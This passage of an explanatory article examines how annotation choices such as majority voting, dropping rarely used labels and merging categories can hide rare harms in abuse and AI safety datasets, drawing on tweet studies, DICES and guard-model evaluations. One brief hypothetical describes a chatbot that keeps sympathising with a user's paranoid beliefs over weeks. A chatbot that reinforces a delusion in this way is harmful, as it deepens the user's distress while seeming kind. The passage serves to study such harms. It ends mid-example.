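Scarcity also seems to matter when developers train language models to answer safely. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in larger categories. A staged training method cut the rates to 7.5% in the small categories and 4.4% in the larger ones. But the categories differ in more than size, and some may be harder to learn.

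### Harms that one item cannot show

Even a perfect sample of tweets may not reveal a harm that spans more than one tweet, as Founta and colleagues acknowledged when they dropped the Cyberbullying category.

The researchers collected tweets in a way that made repetition hard to detect. Suppose someone sends a victim 50 hostile tweets, and Twitter's free service passes on each tweet with a 1% chance. The collection then has about a 9% chance of including two or more of them. The researchers chose 80,000 tweets from a collection that began with 32 million, so two tweets from the same campaign would almost never have reached the workers together. To label bullying, the researchers would have had to fetch the rest of each exchange, or several posts by the same user, as Chatzakou and colleagues had done.

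Some content is harmful only in combination with other content. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown beside a search for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. Their annotators therefore judged the search and the ad together. If they had reviewed the ads alone, they would have correctly labelled the dress harmless and recorded no example of the problem.

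With chatbots, annotators can judge a prompt, a reply, both together or a whole conversation. A user might tell a chatbot over several weeks that colleagues are plotting against them, and get a sympathetic reply each time. An annotator who reads the whole conversation can see that the chatbot has been strengthening a delusion. If annotators see only single replies, they may find each one kind and label it safe. Collecting more conversations won't help if annotators still see one reply at a time.

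### The same tweets with and without context

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli tested how much the surrounding conversation changes people's judgments. They took 8,018 tweets from the 2018 dataset, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet as abusive or not after reading the earlier messages. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without seeing those messages.

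Without context, the majority of annotators labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive. With context, the number fell to 800 (10%). In one thread, a user joked about making a phone call full of swearing, and another replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." The reply looks aggressive on its own, but it is clearly part of the joke when read after the first message.

Menini and colleagues also found that workers were less likely to see abuse when the thread was longer. Part of this came from the tweets themselves, since the ones from long threads had fewer abuse labels even when workers saw them alone. But context still had a larger effect in longer threads:

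| Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive without context | Abusive with context | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 14% | 6% | 56% |

Workers who saw tweets alone relied heavily on swear words. The correlation between profanity and an abusive label was 0.77 without the earlier messages as context and 0.39 with them. This reliance also made the labels easier for a classifier to learn. BERT's F1 score for abuse was 0.83 on the labels given without context and 0.57 on those given with context, where BERT also received one earlier tweet. The gap remained when the researchers gave both versions the same number of abusive and harmless tweets. A high test score may therefore partly reflect annotators and classifiers reacting to the same words.

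In this experiment, context mostly removed abuse labels, so the results offer little evidence that context reveals hidden harm. The net fall of 672 could conceal some tweets that were labelled abusive only when context was shown. The sample was also skewed towards innocent swearing, because the boosted tweets contained offensive words and, by 2019, many of the abusive ones were no longer on Twitter. A smaller experiment on 250 Wikipedia comments, which Menini and colleagues cite, found that context made comments seem more toxic.

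Tonneau and colleagues looked at tweets that their annotators had called neutral but classifiers had rated as very hateful. Many were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without the rest of the conversation. Showing context can therefore correct false alarms and may also uncover missed harms. The balance will depend on which tweets a team has collected.

### Tweets that disappear after labelling

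Some researchers publish only tweet IDs, to protect users' privacy. Anyone who wants the text has to retrieve it from Twitter, but the most abusive tweets are often the first to become unavailable, because users delete them or Twitter suspends the accounts that posted them.

Menini and colleagues tried to retrieve the 2018 tweets in August and September 2019. They recovered about 38% of the abusive and hateful ones and 55% of the rest. As a result, abusive and hateful tweets fell from 32% of the original file to 25% of the recovered tweets, with no change to the labels.

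Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, found a far worse loss in the Waseem and Hovy data. They could retrieve only 12 of the 1,970 tweets labelled racist, because 1,920 came from accounts that had since been suspended and 38 had been deleted. The class was vulnerable because so few people had written the tweets in it. According to Rahman and colleagues, a single user had posted 96% of them. Evans and her co-authors removed the remaining 12 and used the dataset only for sexism, so racism dropped out of the category list.

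A dataset of "benevolent" sexism, meaning sexism phrased as a compliment, shrank almost as much. Of 7,210 tweets, Evans and colleagues could retrieve 2,411, and only 631 of those had different texts because the rest were retweets. They dropped this set too but kept its companion set of openly hostile sexism, so the politely worded harm was again the one lost.

Founta and colleagues avoided this problem by releasing the text and the IDs in separate files. When Evans and colleagues checked the IDs, 46% no longer led to an available tweet, but the dataset still contained the text. Releasing the text keeps rare examples available for training, but it also preserves posts that users deleted. Tonneau and colleagues reduced the privacy risk in their own release by replacing every username with the same placeholder.

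## How votes turn disagreement into a single label

Founta and colleagues gave each tweet the label that received the most of its five votes. A harmful tweet that reaches the annotators can therefore still be labelled harmless if too few of them recognise the harm.

### Majority vote among five annotators

Take the calm threat "We know what time you leave the house". Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of recognising it as a threat, and that the five judge independently. A majority vote labels it harmful only if at least three of them recognise it. There are ten ways to pick three annotators out of five, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6². Adding the chances of four and five gives:

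10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The vote misses 68% of such threats, while a single annotator would have missed 60%. The table gives the same calculation for other harms:

| Chance that one annotator recognises the harm | Chance that at least three of five do | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
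| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% |

A majority vote is more likely than a single annotator to recognise a harm when each annotator recognises it more than half the time. When each recognises it less than half the time, the vote does worse than a single annotator, and adding annotators lowers its accuracy further. Going from five annotators to 15 reduces the chance that a majority recognises the calm threat from 32% to 21%.

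By the same arithmetic, majority vote removes most careless flags. If each annotator wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, three or more of the five will flag the same harmless item only about once in 100,000. For open insults that nearly everyone recognises, a majority of five produces few false flags and few misses. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, cites earlier research that found majority voting simple and efficient, with high-quality results if the annotators are reasonably reliable. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that majority voting also needs no training data.

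Real annotators are less independent than these figures assume. Nearly half of the 2018 annotators were Venezuelan, and if one of them didn't know that a certain English phrase was a threat, others probably didn't either. When annotators tend to miss the same things, their five votes carry less information than five independent votes would.

With more than two labels, a harmless label can also win because the votes for harm are split. Suppose two of five workers label a tweet Normal, and the other three choose Offensive, Hateful and Aggressive, one each. Normal wins, although three of the five workers saw abuse. The shorter 2018 list made this less likely, but two votes for Normal still beat one each for Abusive, Hateful and Spam. A team can avoid the problem by first counting harmful votes against harmless ones, and only then counting the votes for each kind of harm.

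### When one flag is enough

Under the opposite rule, a single flag is enough to label an item harmful. The calm threat then has a 92% chance of being labelled harmful, but every annotator's careless flags count too. If five annotators each wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, 4.9% of harmless items get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵).

Suppose a million tweets include 1,000 calm threats, a prevalence of 0.1%. The rules then compare as follows:

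| Flags needed out of five | Threats labelled harmful | Harmless tweets labelled harmful | Share of flagged tweets that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 922 | about 49,000 | 1.8% |
| Two | 663 | about 980 | 40% |
| Three (majority) | 317 | about 10 | 97% |

Labels from the one-flag rule would be useless for training, because 98% of the tweets labelled as threats would be harmless. But the rule can select tweets for an expert to read again. The expert would read about 54 flagged tweets to find each threat, compared with 1,000 in the unsorted collection. Requiring two flags would reduce the number of tweets to read from almost 50,000 to about 1,640, but would miss another 259 threats.

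The number of tweets the expert must review depends heavily on how careful the annotators are. If each annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless tweets instead of 1%, the one-flag rule sends almost 23% of all harmless tweets to the expert.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for making language models safer, uses three other models to judge whether each answer refuses or complies. It considers an any-vote rule but rejects it in favour of the majority. This is sensible for comparing the average behaviour of models, where one wrong label in a thousand hardly matters. But when a team is looking for a harm that occurs once in a thousand items, that one wrong label could hide the only example.

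### Weighing votes by error rates

Counting flags treats every annotator as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. In their medical example, a patient's record can contain measurement errors, and the patient's "true" response may not be available.

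The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true label, and that each annotator has a fixed chance of giving each possible label to items of each true kind. The estimation goes in circles:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gets it wrong.
3. Use the estimated error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item.
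4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The most probable label is then the one with the highest score, where the sum runs over the annotators who judged the item:

score(label) = log(prevalence of the label) + Σ log P(annotator's answer, if the label is true)

Suppose two annotators out of five flag the calm threat. As before, each recognises 40% of such threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tweets, and the prevalence is 0.1%. With only two possible labels, it is easier to work with odds. Before anyone votes, the odds of a threat are 1 to 999. Each flag multiplies them by 40 (0.4 / 0.01), because annotators flag threats 40 times as often as harmless tweets. Each pass multiplies them by about 0.61 (0.6 / 0.99). The result is:

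(1 / 999) × 40² × 0.606³ ≈ 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 26%. A program that picks the more probable label will still mark the tweet as harmless, as a majority vote would. But the tweet is about 260 times as likely as the average tweet to be a threat, and a file that stores only the final label loses that information.

Picking the more probable label also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a threat does three times as much damage as wrongly flagging a harmless tweet, then a tweet with a 26% chance of being a threat should get the harmful label. Someone still has to decide how severe the harm is, because the model estimates only the probability.

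The weights matter when annotators differ in accuracy. Suppose one of the two who flagged the tweet is better than the rest, recognising 80% of threats and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless tweets. That annotator's flag multiplies the odds by 160, and the probability of a threat rises to 59%. The tweet is now labelled harmful, although only two of the five annotators flagged it. An annotator who clicks at random flags threats and harmless tweets equally often, so each of their answers multiplies the odds by one and has no effect.

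*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the Dawid-Skene model with majority vote in two situations. When most annotators are spammers, they outvote the competent minority, but the model can identify the competent annotators and give them more weight. When there are two types of items and some annotators are expert in only one, majority vote does better because the model gives those annotators too much weight on the other type and mislabels items of that type.

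Rare harms can easily create that second situation. Suppose an annotator recognises 95% of tweets with slurs but hardly any calm threats. Most harmful tweets contain slurs, so the model estimates that this annotator rarely misses harm. When they mark a calm threat as harmless, the model divides the odds of harm by about 20, which can cancel much of what another annotator's flag added.

Treating calm threats as a separate label would help only if there were enough of them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an annotator who judges 1,000 tweets will see about one, which is far too few to estimate how often the annotator recognises such threats. A team can get better estimates by mixing in test items that experts have labelled.

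### The same tweet with two labels

In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) checked whether the 2018 dataset and two older ones each give similar tweets the same label. They trained five classifiers on each dataset and, for every tweet that at least three classifiers got wrong, found the most similarly worded tweet in the same dataset.

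In the 2018 data, this picked out 3,112 of the 4,965 hateful tweets. The closest match was also labelled hateful in only 12% of cases, while it was labelled abusive in 50% and normal in 36%. These numbers overstate the inconsistency, because the researchers had selected tweets that were hard to classify, and tweets with similar wording can have different meanings.

Exact copies of tweets are stronger evidence of inconsistent labelling. Awal and colleagues found that more than 10% of the tweets were retweets, and that most of these had inconsistent labels. One tweet demanded, with a swear word, that film-makers hire trans boys to play trans boys. One copy was labelled Hateful and another Normal. Another user's joke about being annoying was labelled Normal in one copy and Abusive in another.

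Awal and colleagues suspect that different people labelled the copies of a duplicated tweet. This can produce contradictory labels even if everyone works carefully. If 40% of the workers in a pool would call a tweet abusive, the majority of a random panel of five will call it abusive 32% of the time, and two such panels will disagree in about 43% of cases (2 × 0.317 × 0.683). If only 10% of workers would call it abusive, two panels will disagree less than 2% of the time. Contradictory labels are therefore most likely on the tweets that divide people. Removing the duplicates would hide the problem without making the remaining labels more reliable.

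Data for guard models have the same weakness. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing guard models. They chose prompts that their own classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts, and the new annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55. Labels in the rest of the dataset are probably more consistent, because these prompts were chosen for their difficulty.

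### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

A split vote on the calm threat could mean that someone read it too quickly, that the instructions don't say whether a threat has to mention violence, or that some annotators don't consider such a message harmful. Oesterling and colleagues call these causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. The remedies are, respectively, better training for annotators, a clearer policy, and a discussion about whose view should count. Majority vote produces the same kind of label in each case.

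To tell the causes apart, they used data from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. All 123 raters judged every conversation, whereas most annotation projects use three to five raters per item. The raters came from different age and ethnic groups, and a safety expert also labelled each conversation.

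Oesterling and colleagues trained a small model for each rater to predict that person's labels from simple rules. A rule might say that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels, and found three patterns:

- Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. They had misread the task, which was to judge the chatbot's last reply.
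- Some considered it unsafe to change the subject without correcting or refusing the user. The policy didn't say whether this was acceptable.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy was unclear about this too.

They also looked for differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about nature and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

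Finally, they compared each group's rules with rules learned from the overall majority vote. For most groups, they found conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A classifier trained on the majority labels would not learn that these groups saw harm in those conversations. The effect was weaker for women, white raters, Gen Z and people with a degree, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had more influence on the vote.

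Some of the flags that the vote removes are mistakes, including those from raters who misread the task. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their results for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as the ratings of all 123, so some of the disagreement they found may come from carelessness.

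Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful. This applies the one-flag rule to groups and has the same drawback. If many members of a group misread the task, their mistake becomes a rule for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

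Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested whether annotators disagree because they overlook things. They studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. Among disputed posts that every worker labelled hateful or offensive, pairs of workers who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. The workers who disagreed had noticed the same words but differed on whether they made the post offensive or hateful.

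These posts made up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, and Muhumuza and colleagues present this as the central problem. For a safety classifier, the other 57.4% matter more. At least one worker had labelled each of them normal, so the vote decided whether they counted as harmful at all.

The team also tried training on the full split of votes instead of the winning label, so that a 2–1 vote became 67% and 33%. Accuracy stayed at about 80% on undisputed posts and 58% on disputed ones, but the model's average confidence when it confused hateful and offensive posts fell from 71% to 65%. This lower confidence could help an operator decide which posts to send to a person.

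*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority vote is a primary site of demographic discrimination and that agreement scores encourage teams to remove annotators who think differently. The DICES results support part of that criticism, since smaller groups lost more of their judgments. But they also show why a team can't treat every minority flag as a valid view about harm.

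### Who considers an image severe

A vote between harmful and harmless doesn't record how harmful each rater thinks something is. Suppose five raters score two images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The first image gets 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the second gets 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. If any score above zero counts as a vote for harmful, the majority labels the second image harmful and the first harmless, although the first has an average score of 1.6 and the second only 0.6.

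Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected scores on this scale for 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Their 637 raters came from 30 groups, each defined by gender, age group and ethnicity, and between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each image. Agreement was low (0.24, where 1 is perfect), partly because the researchers had deliberately favoured images that had already divided trained raters.

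They then simulated ordinary annotation, with only five raters per image. They drew five scores from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and repeated this 100 times. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that the remaining raters would probably have passed. The bias category had 450 images, so the choice of raters would change the result for about one in 18. White raters missed 17 bias cases that the others flagged.

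A majority vote can miss bias even when the raters are trained. The trained raters' majority vote and two automatic classifiers all labelled 307 of the 450 bias images safe. Measured against the diverse raters' labels, all three missed many more cases of bias than of sexually explicit imagery.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the same scores to test how well each group's ratings track severity. They measured whether a group's higher scores went with a higher chance of real harm, and how well its scores separated harmful images from harmless ones. Nobody can observe true severity, so in its place they used the judgments of trained raters who followed written guidelines and, separately, the combined judgment of all the other crowd raters.

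Groups of Black raters had the lowest results on both tests when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd's combined judgment misses. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters, however, had the weakest match between higher scores and harm under the guidelines. These results show that a crowd's combined score reflects some groups' sense of severity better than others', and that written guidelines can represent a minority's view better than a vote does. They don't show which group is right.

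Votes also discard people's reasons. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines the 5,372 comments by the same 637 raters. Many described reactions that the fixed categories of bias, violence and sexual content did not cover. Fear was the most common emotion, and some raters were disturbed by distorted faces. For an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint, 28 raters ticked "violent", and some explained that people would mistake the paint for blood unless they had seen the prompt. The label alone would suggest that the raters had seen real violence.

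Comments are also biased, because a third of the raters wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each. Like the "other" box in the 2018 study, they can still reveal a harm missing from the list.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label harm. The models often agree with human labels, but less often on difficult items. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched 86.4% of human labels on machine-written texts that might contain hate speech. In most of the mismatches, the model labelled a text hateful that people had labelled harmless (748 texts, against 270 the other way round).

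*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared a model's judgments of chatbot replies with those of five people. All five gave the same rating on only about a quarter of the items. With the ratings reduced to two categories, the model's agreement with the winning human answer was 0.93 when all five people agreed and about 0.76 when only two did. High overall agreement can therefore come mostly from easy items.

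Models also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. One response is to let several models vote. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that this generally brought the result closer to the crowd's majority label, especially when the models came from different families.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that combining human labels by majority vote also raised agreement. It warns that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the vote may override an equally defensible minority reading.

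Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two kinds of automatic judge that score text against written criteria. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the other kind of judge. If three models make the same mistake, they will vote unanimously for the wrong label.

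Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, show how a vote among guard models depends on each guard's own harm taxonomy. They asked five language models harmful questions, with and without documents to consult, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three guards flagged it. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed at a kappa of 0.66, but ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two. The guards flagged these shares of answers:

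| Topic of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |

ShieldGemma checks four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. None of these names fraud, and it flagged almost no answers about fraud. A guard without a category for a harm votes "safe" almost every time, so the two-of-three rule in effect required both Llama Guard and WildGuard to flag these answers. If a second guard had also failed to flag fraud, almost no fraudulent answer could have won a majority, even if the third guard had flagged them all.

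Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried to reduce disagreement by writing longer definitions. Their document on harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with rulings on difficult cases. Three people and three language models applied the same documents to 392 test conversations. The table shows how often each trio failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended harm:

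| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where the two majorities differed and found that annotators had often treated the categories as alternatives. They marked a conversation as financial harm but not also as a nonviolent crime, although the instructions allowed both. The models avoided this mistake because they judged each category separately. Annotators can therefore make a category look rarer than it is by choosing a neighbouring one instead.

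The models' greater consistency doesn't prove that their labels are right, since models can share errors. When Berlin and Swanda develop a definition, they trace each disagreement between models to the passage that caused it, have an AI system draft a clearer rule, and ask a person to approve the change. For a harm that few annotators recognise, a single dissenting judgment can still change the definition under this process, whereas a majority vote would discard it.

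## When confused or little-used labels are merged or dropped

In the 2018 study, Founta and colleagues used workers' votes to label each tweet and, in the pilot, to decide which labels to keep. After two rounds of labelling, they compared the votes for the five kinds of abuse, merged three labels whose votes overlapped, and dropped one that workers hardly used.

### How the team compared labels

For each label, the researchers listed how many votes it had received on every tweet. They then compared these lists two at a time. Suppose four tweets received these votes:

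| | Tweet 1 | Tweet 2 | Tweet 3 | Tweet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Hateful | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the votes for one label rise and fall with the votes for another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is zero because tweets 1 and 3 have more Offensive votes than tweets 2 and 4 but the same average number of Hateful votes, four.

Spearman's correlation does the same calculation with ranks instead of vote counts, so one tweet with an extreme count matters less. Kendall's tau checks, for every pair of tweets, whether the tweet with more votes for one label also has more votes for the other. Both are also zero in this example.

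Cosine similarity gives a very different answer:

Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²) = 80 / (10.2 × 8.25) ≈ 0.95

Here a and b are the two labels' votes on each tweet. The formula doesn't subtract the average, so two labels that workers use on the same tweets score high even if their votes don't rise and fall together.

The team also counted how often labels appeared together on a tweet. They didn't publish the counts, but reported that workers often confused Abusive with Offensive, and Offensive with Aggressive and Hateful.

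None of these tests measures confusion directly. Workers could tick several kinds of abuse for one tweet, and someone who ticks both Hateful and Aggressive for a furious rant against Muslims has not confused the two. Confusion can also produce a negative correlation. If five workers each toss a coin to choose either Offensive or Abusive, a tweet with four votes for Offensive has one for Abusive, and a tweet with two has three. The correlation is −1, although the workers treat the labels as interchangeable. Allowing several ticks weakens this effect, but it remains whenever workers tick only one.

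The correlations may also reflect the number of judgments per tweet, which varied in the second round. A tweet with twenty judgments will tend to have more votes for every label than one with ten, so this alone would have raised the correlations if the team compared raw counts. They describe the lists as votes and don't mention adjusting for the number of judgments.

### The second-round results

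The table shows the results for the 88 tweets in the second round. An asterisk marks p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if the two labels' votes were unrelated.

| Pair of labels | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Cosine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, Abusive | 0.32* | 0.41* | 0.29* | 0.74 | Merged |
| Offensive, Aggressive | 0.06 | 0.25* | 0.19* | 0.48 | Merged |
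| Abusive, Aggressive | 0.01 | 0.27* | 0.20* | 0.45 | Merged |
| Abusive, Cyberbullying | 0.24* | 0.24* | 0.20* | 0.50 | Cyberbullying dropped |
| Offensive, Cyberbullying | 0.23* | 0.19 | 0.16* | 0.50 | Cyberbullying dropped |
| Aggressive, Cyberbullying | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.27 | Cyberbullying dropped |
| Hateful, Cyberbullying | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | Cyberbullying dropped |
| Abusive, Hateful | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.62 | Kept apart |
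| Offensive, Hateful | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.10 | 0.54 | Kept apart |
| Hateful, Aggressive | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.37 | Kept apart |

Offensive and Abusive have the clearest link, with a modest Pearson correlation of 0.32 (p = 0.002). Squaring this gives about 0.10, so variation in the votes for one label accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the votes for the other.

The team merged Abusive and Aggressive, which have a Pearson correlation of 0.01 but a Spearman correlation of 0.27. This can happen if votes for the two labels rise together slightly on most tweets, but a few tweets get very many votes for one label and hardly any for the other. Such tweets would suggest that workers can sometimes tell the two labels apart.

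The Pearson and Spearman correlations between Abusive and Cyberbullying are both 0.24. Apart from Offensive and Abusive, they are the only pair with a significant result on all three coefficients, and their cosine similarity is higher than that of Abusive and Aggressive. Based on the second round alone, there was a stronger case for merging Cyberbullying into Abusive than for merging Aggressive into it. The researchers noted the correlation but dropped Cyberbullying.

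The first round better supports the merger the researchers chose. In that round, Abusive had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 and a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with Aggressive, and only 0.04 and 0.07 with Cyberbullying. But the researchers had little confidence in these results because each tweet had so few judgments. The first round also showed a slightly negative correlation between Offensive and Aggressive (Kendall −0.11, p = 0.047). The researchers reported this as a significant relationship, although it means that tweets with more votes for one label tended to have fewer for the other.

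All of these numbers are imprecise because they come from only 88 tweets. The 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.24 runs from about 0.03 to 0.43, and for 0.01 it runs from about −0.20 to 0.22. The data therefore can't establish whether Cyberbullying or Aggressive was closer to Abusive.

The team also ran 30 tests per round, covering ten pairs of labels with three coefficients each, so one or two results per round would be significant on average even if no labels were related. Under a strict correction, which divides the 5% limit by all 60 tests, only Offensive and Abusive in the second round and Abusive and Aggressive in the first remain significant, both on the rank-based measures. This gives some support for merging the three labels, with Abusive at the centre. Cyberbullying received so few votes that the tests provide little evidence on whether it was related to the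 others.

### Why the team dropped Cyberbullying

Founta and colleagues dropped Cyberbullying mainly because workers rarely chose it, and partly because a single tweet can't show repetition. The second reason is sound, since a label based on guesses about other tweets is of little use. The first is much weaker, because the count depends on which 300 tweets the team happened to show workers.

Neither reason applies to threats. Cyberbullying was the only label whose definition mentioned them, and a threat doesn't have to be repeated. "We know what time you leave the house" can frighten someone the first time they read it. The team could have dropped repeated harassment, which workers couldn't see, and kept a label for threats, which they could sometimes see. They could also have merged Cyberbullying into Abusive and added threats to that label's definition.

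Without the label, a threat full of swearing still fits Abusive, and a threat against someone because of their religion fits Hateful. A calm threat against a former girlfriend fits neither, so a worker who follows the definitions carefully would mark it Normal.

Dropping the Cyberbullying label probably did little damage within the pilot. Tweets with Cyberbullying votes tended to also have many votes for Abusive and Offensive, so most of them could move to the merged Abusive label. The greater risk was to the 80,000 tweets that workers labelled afterwards, which could include threats unlike any in the pilot.

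A 2017 experiment shows that label counts and worker agreement reveal little about threats. In *Modifying Existing Aggression and Verbal Violence Scales for Measuring Harassment*, Guberman and Hemphill adapted a psychological questionnaire on aggression so that crowd workers could apply it to tweets. Workers judged whether each of 14 statements was characteristic of a tweet, and two of the statements described threats of physical violence. The tweets came from #GamerGate, a controversy over video games that had drawn media attention for harassment from both sides.

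Workers marked only two of the 900 tweets as violent threats, but in a practice round, pairs of workers had agreed 94% of the time on both statements about threats, compared with an average of 70% across the questionnaire. Guberman and Hemphill explain that workers could agree that a tweet contained no threat, but not that it did. Neither the low count nor the high agreement shows whether workers can recognise a threat. The researchers would have dropped threats if they had chosen labels by how often workers used them, but would have ranked threats among the best labels if they had chosen by percentage agreement.

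The same study found only two tweets that disclosed someone's private information. One worker suspected a third case but didn't mark it because the information no longer appeared in the conversation. Some rare harms may therefore seem rarer than they are because the evidence has disappeared.

### Why merging can raise kappa

Merging labels can never lower percentage agreement. Having fewer labels also makes chance agreement more likely. Kappa corrects for chance, so one might expect it to show whether a merger is a real improvement.

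It doesn't. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that any table with at least three categories, apart from trivial cases, contains a pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. He built on a condition that Schouten published in 1986. Merging categories i and j raises kappa exactly when:

(pij + pji) / (pi+ p+j + pj+ p+i) > (1 − po) / (1 − pe)

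Here pij is the share of items that the first annotator puts in category i and the second puts in category j. pi+ is the share that the first annotator puts in i, and p+j is the share that the second puts in j. As before, po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance.

The left-hand fraction divides how often annotators split between the two categories by how often they would do so by chance, given how often they use each category. The right-hand side is the same ratio for all disagreements, which equals 1 − kappa. Merging two categories therefore raises kappa if annotators mix them up more often, relative to chance, than they mix up categories in general.

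This also explains why some merger always works. Summing the numerator of the left-hand fraction over every pair of categories gives 1 − po, and summing the denominator gives 1 − pe. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted average of the pairs' ratios, so unless all the ratios are equal, at least one is above the average and one below it.

In an example that Warrens takes from Cohen, the mother and father in each of 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa between mothers and fathers was 0.49. Merging two of the descriptions changes kappa to 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56, depending on which two are merged.

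Repeated mergers can have a much larger effect. In a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, kappa was 0.18 with five categories. Merging categories one at a time raised it to 0.26, 0.33 and then 0.41, though the underlying data hadn't changed. A team that keeps merging labels to improve kappa can nearly always find another merger that raises it, until only two labels are left.

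Warrens warns against using statistics alone to improve a set of categories, because the new categories may be more reliable but no longer make sense as a description of the subject.

### An example with insults and threats

Suppose two annotators each label 1,000 posts as normal, insult or threat:

| | Annotator B: normal | Annotator B: insult | Annotator B: threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
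| Annotator A: normal | 880 | 20 | 5 | 905 |
| Annotator A: insult | 20 | 50 | 8 | 78 |
| Annotator A: threat | 5 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| Total | 905 | 78 | 17 | 1,000 |

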